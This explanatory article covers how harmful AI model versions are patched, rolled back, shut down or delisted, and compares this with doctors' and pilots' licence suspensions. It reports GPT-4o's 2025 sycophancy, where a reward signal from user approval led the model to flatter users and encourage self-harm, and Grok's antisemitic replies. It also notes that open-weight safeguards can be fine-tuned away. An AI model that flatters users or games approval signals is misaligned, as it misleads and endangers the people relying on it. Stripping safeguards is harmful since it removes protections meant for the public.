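# Recall, rollback and delisting of harmful AI model versions

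## The ways a deployed model version can be taken back

An AI model can turn out to be harmful after its release. It may help people break into computers, encourage a distressed user to self-harm, or fail in some way that nobody thought to test. Its developer can then correct it, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. App stores and model repositories can also stop distributing it, regulators can order it off the market, and courts can enforce settlements that restrict it. For example, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, shut it off for all users three days later because of a US export-control order, and reopened it on 1 July with a new filter, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

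Every way of taking back a model version raises four questions: who can trigger it and what they must find first, how fast it takes effect, whether it reaches every copy of the model, and what people who rely on the model lose. Licensing boards face much the same questions when they suspend a doctor or a lawyer.

### What there is to take back

A deployed AI model has several parts. The core part is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The developer adds system instructions, a text that sets the model's role and limits before a conversation begins. Many developers also run safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A model version is one fixed set of weights, together with the instructions and classifiers used with it, under a particular name or date. Fable 5 and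 Mythos 5 shared the same weights but were separate versions because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

People reach a version by several routes. Some use the developer's app or website. Businesses connect their software to the model through a programming interface (API), often without their customers knowing whose model it is. Cloud companies resell access. Some developers also publish open weights, a file that anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The route affects how a version can be taken back or restored. When Anthropic reopened Fable 5, it started with its own services, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to follow separately.

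### Served and downloaded models

The weights of a served model stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests to those computers and receive only the model's answers. When an engineer swaps the weights or tightens a filter, the change applies to every user's next request, and nobody has to install anything. A developer who hosts a model can also monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access and discontinue the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses each of these controls over any copy that someone has downloaded.

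*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between served and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a served model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Anyone who has the file can also trivially disable filters that run beside the model, and can use fine-tuning (further training on new examples) to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the weights.

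Repositories can still take down a published weights file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removal significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone adopt a corrected version. File size is little obstacle to keeping a copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. A leak has the same effect as publication. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that after a leak, the developer can no longer decommission the systems that other people build on the weights.

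### Patch, rollback, shutdown and the terms of product law

A patch changes the instructions, filters or weights of a version while it stays in service. A rollback replaces a newer version with an earlier one. A shutdown cuts off access to a version for all its users, whether or not another model replaces it. Fable 5 was shut down and came back with a patch, the new classifier, but was not rolled back. In a delisting, the operator of a store, repository or cloud catalogue removes an app or model from it.

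The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product law. A withdrawal stops further supply of a product that has not yet reached its users, and a recall gets back, disables or corrects a product that users already have. The wording differs by statute. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) counts disabling a system's use as a recall, so a shutdown can be a recall in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules (eCFR) include corrections that leave the product where it is, so a patch to medical software can also be a recall in the United States. Everyday usage is even looser. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model", although it had to carry out a shutdown.

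### From one user to everyone

Most incidents do not call for a shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, sorts the measures open to a developer into five groups, running roughly from narrow to total. Much of its approach comes from how cybersecurity teams handle intrusions.

| Group | What the developer can do | Corresponding remedy |
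|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a person or group, or keep access open only for an approved list | None of the six; the version stays as it is |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | None of the six; use slows down |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in, stop users from fine-tuning, train a dangerous skill away | Usually a patch |
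| Limits on uses | Bar high-stakes applications, cut the model off from web browsing and other tools | A patch or a change in the terms of use |
| Shutdown | Take the version off the market, power down its computers, destroy it, bar its return until an independent review | Shutdown |

Developers can combine these measures, for example by keeping a version running for hospitals and outside auditors while cutting off everyone else's access. A rollback is slightly less severe than a shutdown, since users lose the new version but keep a service. It helps only if the older version lacks the fault, and where that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues advise pulling earlier versions too. Withdrawal and delisting can be less drastic than they look, because they stop new supply but leave existing copies alone. A recall may be anything from a correction to the disabling of every unit.

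News coverage gives a rough idea of how often anyone uses such measures. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 6,893 records from three public databases of AI incidents. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the records mentioned that someone had disabled, removed, suspended or limited a system or one of its features. However, each record is based on a single media article, and promised restrictions count the same as actual ones. The researchers did not check whether any measure worked.

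### What developers can prepare

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers do most of the work before an incident. A developer should first model the threats it expects and set a threshold for each. In their biological weapons example, if there is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps access open only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model until it has fixed the problem. The developer should also write a response plan that names the team, the roles and the person who decides, and then have staff rehearse it.

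Deciding who can order a shutdown is delicate, because a company wants one whenever it is necessary and at no other time. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, and to Amazon, where customer-service agents can pull a defective product from sale. Spreading authority this widely speeds up the response but also raises the number of false alarms, and staff who see too many of those stop treating alerts as emergencies. They propose a low bar for gentle measures such as filtering and a high bar for shutdown.

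Customer contracts should allow the developer to restrict or remove a model, and should exempt these actions from any promise of uninterrupted service, so that the developer is not under pressure to bring a dangerous version back early. Customers in safety-critical work need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

The framework covers only models whose developer still controls access, and its restrictions are largely unenforceable on open models. It was also a proposal, and the field has been slow to build on it. Nearly three years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed the need for standard playbooks on when to revoke API access or roll back a version.

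### Where the time goes

The delay between a fault and a working service has four intervals.

Detection is the interval between the first harm and its recognition by someone responsible. Developers learn of faults from automated monitoring, repeated testing, user complaints and the press. Open weights cause problems in this interval as well as the later ones because developers cannot monitor deployments or spot patterns of abuse, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

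Someone must then decide whether to shut the model down. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving unrelated answers at 1 a.m. An automatic limit suspends access for all but a few essential customers, and by 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the company's playbook and shuts the model down without waiting for further approval. Without the playbook, the decision would have had to wait until someone senior was awake.

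Execution is the time it takes to carry out the decision on the developer's own computers and through every reseller. Restoration, the last interval, ends when users have an acceptable service again. It can be long, because the developer has to find the cause, repair it and test the repair. An old set of weights may not be enough to restore an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions in other software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists things a recovery may need, including the earlier configuration, a compatible form of the agent's memory and matching versions of its tools. A rollback cannot reverse some of the actions an agent has already taken.

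The first three intervals determine how much harm occurs before the remedy takes effect. Roughly:

**H ≈ r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_execute) + S**

H is the total number of harmful interactions, r is the number per hour, the three t's are times in hours, and S is the number of harmful interactions that surviving copies cause afterwards. The formula excludes restoration because the faulty version is out of service by then, but restoration does add to the burden on users.

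Suppose, hypothetically, that a served model produces 200 harmful interactions an hour, and the developer needs 240 hours to notice, 24 to decide and 6 to act. If no copies survive, the total is 200 × 270, or 54,000 harmful interactions. Cutting execution from six hours to one reduces the total to 53,000, an improvement of less than 2%. Halving the detection time through better monitoring reduces it to 30,000. A temporary cap on use that lowers the rate to 50 an hour during the 30 hours of deciding and acting prevents 4,500 harmful interactions, compared with 1,000 for faster execution.

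If the fault is obvious, and detection and decision take an hour each, the total is 1,600 harmful interactions with six hours of execution and 600 with one hour. Faster execution again prevents 1,000 harmful interactions, but here that is most of the total. If downloaded copies of the first model survived and produced 10 harmful interactions an hour, they would match the original 54,000 in 225 days.

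The formula assumes a steady rate and harms of similar size, and both assumptions can fail. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2012 trading-software fault that cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. One answer that explains how to make a pathogen may do more harm than thousands of other bad answers, and a shutdown comes too late once the user has it. For dangers of this kind, they recommend automatic filters that act before the answer reaches the user.

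### The cost to people who rely on the model

Even a small patch can disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. A shutdown is far more disruptive because it can break every application built on the version, and O'Brien and colleagues think the interruption itself could lead to deaths in some industries. Advance notice makes planned retirements less disruptive, but an emergency leaves no time for it. OpenAI, for instance, announces planned retirements by email and on a public page and allows a transition period, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

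The expense also affects whether a developer acts. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Few people had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw models that many customers depend on, particularly if those customers could move to a less cautious competitor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses this worry with a design rule: a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown, and if it has, the ability to stop the system must be restored before the system takes any further safety-relevant action.

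## How a professional licence is suspended or revoked

In the United States, a doctor needs a licence from each state where they practise. A state medical board grants the licence and can later restrict, suspend or revoke it. California, with about 155,000 active physician licences, publishes figures for each stage of the disciplinary process.

### From complaint to charges

Medical boards mostly learn of problems from others. *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, lists patients, hospitals, government agencies and other states' boards as sources of complaints and reports. California law requires insurers to report malpractice settlements and hospitals to report their own disciplinary actions against doctors.

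Most complaints end at the first review. The Medical Board of California received 9,707 complaints about physicians in the year to June 2025, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). Its complaint unit closed 7,584 and sent 1,012 to investigators. The board could not act on about a third of the closed complaints, often because they were outside its jurisdiction. In another fifth, the complainant did not respond to the board.

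Investigators collect medical records, interview the doctor and usually ask an expert in the same specialty whether the care met the accepted standard. If the evidence is strong enough, the board refers the case to the state attorney general, whose lawyers draft the formal charges, called an accusation. In the same year the board referred 445 cases and filed 239 accusations.

The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) gives the time that each stage took in the year to June 2026:

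| Stage | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the complaint | 162 | 43 |
| Investigation by the state's health-quality unit | 549 | 536 |
| Drafting of formal charges | 99 | 84 |
| From charges to final outcome | 349 | 314 |
| Whole process, for cases that go through the attorney general | 1,131 | 1,142 |

The rows do not add up to the total because different cases pass through each stage. The whole process takes about three years, and nearly half of that is investigation. Cases that follow a criminal conviction are quicker to investigate, at 263 days on average, probably because a court has already established the facts. Investigations of inappropriate prescribing average 602 days. The total has fallen from 1,343 days in 2022–23, but complaints rose by 24% in the latest year, and the number waiting for a first review rose by 72%.

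### Hearing, sanction and return

A doctor who contests the charges gets a hearing before an administrative law judge, a state official who hears evidence much as a trial judge does. In California the board must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" standard used in most civil suits. The judge proposes a decision, which a panel of board members can adopt, change or reject. Doctors can also settle with the board and skip the hearing.

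Sanctions range from a public reprimand to revocation. In the year to June 2026, California's board revoked 40 licences and accepted the surrender of 90 more from doctors who faced charges or expected them. It put 121 doctors on probation and publicly reprimanded 118. Patients have to find another doctor after a revocation, but probation lets their doctor keep working under conditions such as monitoring, extra training or drug tests.

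A sanctioned doctor can ask the board to reconsider and then ask a court to overturn the decision. A doctor who has lost a licence can also petition to get it back, usually after several years and with evidence of rehabilitation, but few do. In California, about 125 doctors lost or surrendered a licence in each of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The state's board received 13 reinstatement petitions in the first year, granted two and denied seven. In the second year, it received 11, granted four and denied one.

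### Evidence that boards act too rarely

*Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, uses federal records to compare how often state boards took action that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise. Ohio had the highest rate, 1.82 actions a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors, and Indiana the lowest, 0.17, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*. Public Citizen attributes the gap to the boards and thinks many of them are "dangerously lax".

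Doctors in Ohio are unlikely to be ten times worse than doctors in Indiana, so much of the difference probably comes from the boards. But the ranking cannot show what the right rate is, and it doesn't count problems that a board catches early and resolves through retraining.

A doctor who faces charges can keep seeing patients for the roughly three years that a case takes, unless the board obtains an emergency order or the doctor agrees to stop.

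### Suspension before a full hearing

A summary suspension takes effect before a full hearing and stops the licence holder from practising. The Federation of State Medical Boards gives sexual misconduct and impairment by alcohol or drugs as typical grounds.

California's version is the interim suspension order. Under the statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 11529*, an administrative law judge must find that the doctor has broken the law on medical practice, is about to break it, or cannot practise safely because of a mental or physical condition. The judge must also find that letting the doctor continue would endanger public health, safety or welfare. Instead of a full suspension, the judge can choose a narrower order, such as supervision or a ban on prescribing certain drugs.

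A doctor normally gets 15 days' notice of the hearing on an interim suspension order, and the board has to show only that the danger is more likely than not, according to *Interim Suspension Orders*, a law firm's guide. If someone could suffer serious injury before that hearing, the judge can suspend the licence on written statements alone but must hold a hearing within 20 days. The board then has 30 days to file full charges, or the suspension lapses. Other states follow a similar pattern. The Maryland Board of Physicians summarily suspended one doctor on 19 November 2026 and affirmed the suspension two weeks later.

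Boards use this power sparingly. In 2024–25, California's board obtained 30 interim suspension orders, up from 13 the year before, along with 26 other emergency suspensions and restrictions. Half of these 56 orders concerned illness or the doctor's own use of drugs or alcohol, and only eight concerned negligence or incompetence. One likely reason is that a failed drug test is much quicker to prove than incompetence, which may be just as dangerous but usually takes an expert review to establish.

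The US Constitution limits how far states can go. Courts treat a professional licence as property, which a state cannot take away without due process of law. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. The Court ruled for the government and named three considerations:

- the private interest at stake
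- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards

Roughly, due process calls for an extra safeguard when it would prevent enough wrongful harm to justify its cost and delay. Courts weigh these factors without putting numbers on them. A suspended doctor loses income and reputation, and a judge who relies on written statements may get the facts wrong. But waiting for a full hearing leaves patients at risk. The usual compromise is to suspend first and hold a hearing soon afterwards.

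A state that suspends a licence before a hearing must provide one promptly afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to act before a hearing, but held the suspension unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

### Emergency revocation for pilots

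The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works to a much tighter timetable. It can revoke a pilot's certificate with immediate effect if it determines that an emergency exists and that air safety requires it. Federal law (section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code) and the rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, then set these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
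|---|---|
| Pilot asks the NTSB to review whether there was an emergency | 48 hours after receiving the order |
| NTSB answers that request | 5 days after the request |
| Pilot appeals against the revocation itself | 10 days after receiving the order |
| NTSB makes its final decision on the appeal | 60 days after the appeal |

An appeal usually puts the FAA's order on hold, so the pilot can keep flying. An emergency order stays in force during the appeal unless the NTSB finds that there was no emergency.

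A pilot therefore gets a final ruling in little more than two months, compared with about three years in an ordinary medical case in California. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the FAA's emergency cases begin with the order and leave out the earlier investigation. Still, the law lets the agency ground a dangerous pilot at once without making the pilot wait indefinitely to challenge the decision. Because the certificate is federal, the pilot loses it in every state on the same day.

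### How a sanction follows a doctor across states

A medical board can take away only its own state's licence, but 24% of US physicians hold more than one, according to the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*. Boards use two information systems to help keep track of these physicians.

The National Practitioner Data Bank is a federal register that Congress created in 1986. Boards must report their sanctions to it, and hospitals must check it before they let a doctor practise there and every two years afterwards. California's board sent it 527 reports in 2024–25. The Federation of State Medical Boards runs a separate service that alerts boards within 24 hours when another state has disciplined one of their doctors.

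Each board has to take its own action, known as reciprocal discipline, because an alert does not change anyone's licence. This can be fairly quick. Maryland's board put one doctor on probation within two months of an Iowa order of 17 September 2026. In February 2026, Washington, DC, suspended one doctor's licence and accepted the surrender of another's because of actions in neighbouring Maryland, as DC Health's *Medicine Disciplinary Actions 2026* (2026) records.

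Licensing boards can also act far too slowly. Arizona revoked one doctor's licence in March 2023, but California did not suspend that doctor's California licence until December 2025, according to a Medical Board of California (2026) case file. California law allows an immediate suspension in this situation, so the board already had the power to act during those 33 months. In July 2026 the board had 163 out-of-state cases pending, 34 of them at least a year old.

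Patients cannot easily protect themselves in the meantime. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021* points out that the public has no access to the Data Bank's information on individual doctors. Patients have to look up each state's records separately instead.

### How a model differs from a doctor

Most AI models, unlike doctors, don't need a licence before they start work, so a regulator that wants to stop one has to use some other legal power. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to issue an order against Claude Fable 5 without a prior hearing. Permits for self-driving cars are closer to a professional licence, because a regulator can suspend a company's permit and take its cars off the road.

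Delay does more harm with a served model than with a doctor, because a doctor sees one patient at a time, while the model may hold millions of conversations a day, all with the same fault. If a regulator took 1,131 days to act, as in the average California case, the earlier example's 200 harmful interactions an hour would add up to about 5.4 million. However, shutting down a served model stops every copy under the developer's control, whereas a doctor who loses one state's licence may still hold another. If the model's weights are open, revocation would bind only hospitals and others that obey the law.

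A licensing system also has to decide what the licence covers. A doctor who moves to another state is still the same person, but a developer can retire a model version and release a successor with a new name, much of the same training data and perhaps the same fault. Even when no one is trying to evade a revocation, different names don't always mean different models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, shared the same weights. If the licence covered only one exact set of weights, a little further training would produce a model outside the revocation, but if it covered everything a developer makes, revoking it over one bad version could also remove sound ones. A model register equivalent to the Data Bank would therefore have to record which model each version came from and which products use it.

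Medical discipline also tries to change how doctors behave. The threat of losing a licence can make a doctor more careful, and probation gives the doctor time to improve. In California, 540 physicians were on probation in July 2026, and 27 had completed it in the previous three months. The threat of revocation has no such effect on a model, but it may influence the developer if the model earns enough money or the sanction also covers future versions. The developer can also retrain the model, but retraining changes the weights, so somebody has to test the model again, including for new faults.

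Models are easier to regulate than doctors in one respect, because a regulator can suspend a model and still run thousands of tests on an exact copy. Testing can therefore correct a mistaken suspension quickly, which affects the balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A model also has no livelihood to lose, although its developer has revenue at stake and its users may depend on it, and the public interest in stopping a widespread fault is large. These factors favour something like the FAA's approach, with immediate suspension and a short deadline for review.

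### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some health researchers want to license medical AI roughly as states license clinicians. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) starts from a weakness in the current system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Generative AI can do many tasks, and it may be unclear who answers to the regulator when one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it and others add plug-ins.

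*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how the proposal would work. An AI system would first have to pass the equivalent of a national board examination and then a supervised pilot, similar to a residency, at an accredited health system. Its licence would specify which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. It would retake updated tests every year, and its developers would report on its clinical performance.

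A digital licensing board would receive complaints. It could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Each hospital could also deactivate a model on its own premises if performance fell below a set threshold.

The public database would avoid the secrecy of the National Practitioner Data Bank, and hospitals' power to deactivate a model could stop local harm long before a board reached a decision. The proposals for discipline and annual testing are less convincing. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal board but suggest that state medical boards could handle discipline, and a state board may take three years over a case. Annual tests may also miss faults in a served model because its developer can change it at any time.

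In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" that might allow more flexible oversight. They see difficulties in deciding who is responsible for a system and in making sure that regulators have enough expertise. The proposal partly addresses both. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as a system gained independence. Accredited health systems would supply much of the expertise. The proposal does not settle how to divide blame between the company that built a model and the one that adapted it.

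Existing law is another obstacle. According to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note by the law firm Quarles, most states' medical and pharmacy laws are written for human prescribers, and some states have passed laws to require them. But the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow AI to prescribe without a human's approval.

### Utah's prescription pilots

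Utah has gone furthest in practice, although it does not license AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waives state rules for particular companies. In January 2026, a system from Doctronic began renewing existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

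In the first of the pilot's three phases, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the review happens soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. The system cannot start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances.

The state medical board learned of the agreement only after the system was running. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that without it patients could spend months or years on unsuitable treatment.

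The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was only advisory. The board, which disciplines Utah's doctors, therefore could not suspend an AI system that did part of their work. That power belonged to an office whose official aims include protecting the public and fostering innovation.

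That office can act far more quickly than a medical board. The Utah statute, as published by FindLaw, lets it remove a participant at any time and for any reason, and gives participants no expectation of a property right or licence. Without a property right, a company would struggle to demand the hearing that due process gives a doctor. A true AI licence might restore that protection and slow removal, unless lawmakers wrote it differently. The refusal in April shows that the power to act within a day does not help if the body with that power sees no reason to use it.

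Outside doctors were at least cautious about the evidence so far. Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that initial results suggested the programme was working, but the following month the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board with its own concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards. The first-phase results also cannot show how safe the system would be alone, because a physician was there to catch its errors.

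The state has since tightened its oversight. The medical board now has a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To move to the second phase, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list Doctronic can renew, much as a medical board might restrict a doctor's prescribing.

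In October 2026 Utah approved a Nolla Health system that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To move past this stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped it. The company must report any severe harm or critical failure within 24 hours, which immediately returns every prescription to physician review. Patients then keep their service while the state investigates.

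Ending an agreement has a narrower effect than revoking a doctor's licence. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic would lose its exemption from the state's rules if the agreement ended, but it could still use the same model for anything that ordinary law allows, in Utah or elsewhere.

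## Rollback by the developer

A developer can withdraw its own model version without a hearing or a regulator's permission. If it has kept the previous version and has the computers to run it, it can switch users back within a day or so. But the developer also decides whether anything is wrong with the model, and it has a financial interest in that decision because it earns money from the model.

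### How a rollback works

A large AI service runs many copies of a model on many computers. Software called a router sends each request to one of these copies. To release a new version, engineers load its weights onto some of the computers and send them a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%. If all goes well, they raise the share in steps until the new version handles all the traffic. A rollback reverses these steps.

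How long a rollback takes depends largely on whether the old version is still running. If it is, engineers can redirect traffic to it within minutes. Otherwise they have to reload the old weights and check that they still work with the rest of the service, such as its memory of earlier conversations. Switching all users at once could also overload the servers. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025, in order to keep the service stable and avoid new faults, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

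Keeping old versions running is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing weights is much cheaper, and Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It can therefore restore an old version, but this takes longer than switching back to one that is still running.

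Releasing a version in stages limits the harm before a rollback. The earlier hypothetical model, with 200 harmful interactions an hour, would produce 9,600 in its first 48 hours at full release but only about 96 if it handled 1% of the traffic. The drawback is that a small trial can miss a rare fault. If the fault appears in a fraction p of conversations and the trial covers n conversations, the chance of it appearing at least once is:

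**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing an example. A trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 63% chance, and somebody still has to recognise the example as a fault.

### Dated versions and general names

Developers offer models under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, always refers to the same version. A general name, such as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, refers to whichever version the developer currently serves. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

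General names make a rollback easy, because the developer can point the name back to the earlier version and every customer who uses it switches without doing anything. Many won't know that the model was updated or rolled back. Customers who use a dated name avoid a faulty update. However, if the dated version is harmful, the developer has to either change what the name refers to, which defeats the purpose of a dated name, or withdraw the version and break any software that depends on it.

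People who use a chatbot through its app often can't choose a dated version. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the most recent dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, and as of August 2026 OpenAI had not offered one that matched later changes to the model. Anyone who preferred the later GPT-4o therefore had no fixed copy to return to.

A single name can also cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT referred to a group of models, with a router that chose which one would answer (Fortune, 2025). Rolling back one model would change only some answers, and users might not know which model had given them bad advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

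### Why instructions change faster than weights

System instructions are text, so an engineer can edit them in minutes. A developer can also add a filter without changing the weights, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's new classifier.

Changing a model's weights requires training. For an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result.

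If the combined model has a fault, engineers have to work out which adjustments caused it, then retrain and re-evaluate the model, which can take weeks. A developer in a hurry therefore usually edits the instructions first, restores the old weights next and retrains last. Editing the instructions may only hide the fault, because the weights that produced it are still in use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

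On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In the first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, explained how that feedback had affected training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding a thumbs-up can also reward agreement. In some cases, ChatGPT's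 memory of a user made the problem worse.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the old one. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

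A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

OpenAI's dates fit the four intervals as follows:

| Interval | What happened | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The release began on Thursday 24 April. Staff monitored it over the weekend, and the problem was clear by Sunday | 3 days |
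| Decision | Staff changed the instructions late on Sunday as an interim fix, and chose a full rollback by Monday 28 April | Less than a day |
| Execution | Engineers moved users back to the earlier version | 24 hours |
| Restoration | The earlier version was already an acceptable service | No extra time |

Detection took longest, even though OpenAI was watching for problems. The new instructions, an interim fix, reduced the harm, though acting on the testers' unease would have prevented all of it. As a simplified example, if the harm ran at a steady rate from noon on Friday, the instructions halved it from midnight on Sunday, and the rollback finished at noon on Tuesday, then the instructions would have prevented nearly a fifth of the harm.

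OpenAI promised to change its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the update it rolled back in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. These promises should make a bad release less likely, but they don't set a threshold or deadline for future rollbacks.

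### Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

According to xAI, the fault lay in Grok's instructions, not the underlying model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software accidentally added an old set of instructions. Staff saw bad replies the next morning and ran experiments that identified three lines as responsible. These told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone and context of the user's post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. With these lines in place, Grok echoed hateful posts when it should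 have refused to answer.

xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It deleted the old instructions, simulated the conversations that had gone wrong and brought Grok back within days. Other services that used the same model stayed available throughout. This was a shutdown of one service followed by a patch, and xAI had no need to restore older weights.

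xAI stopped the harm much sooner than OpenAI, whose GPT-4o update was in service for more than four days. Grok's fault was also far easier to see, because its replies were public and nobody needed a specialised test to recognise praise for Hitler. ChatGPT flattered people in private conversations that many of them enjoyed.

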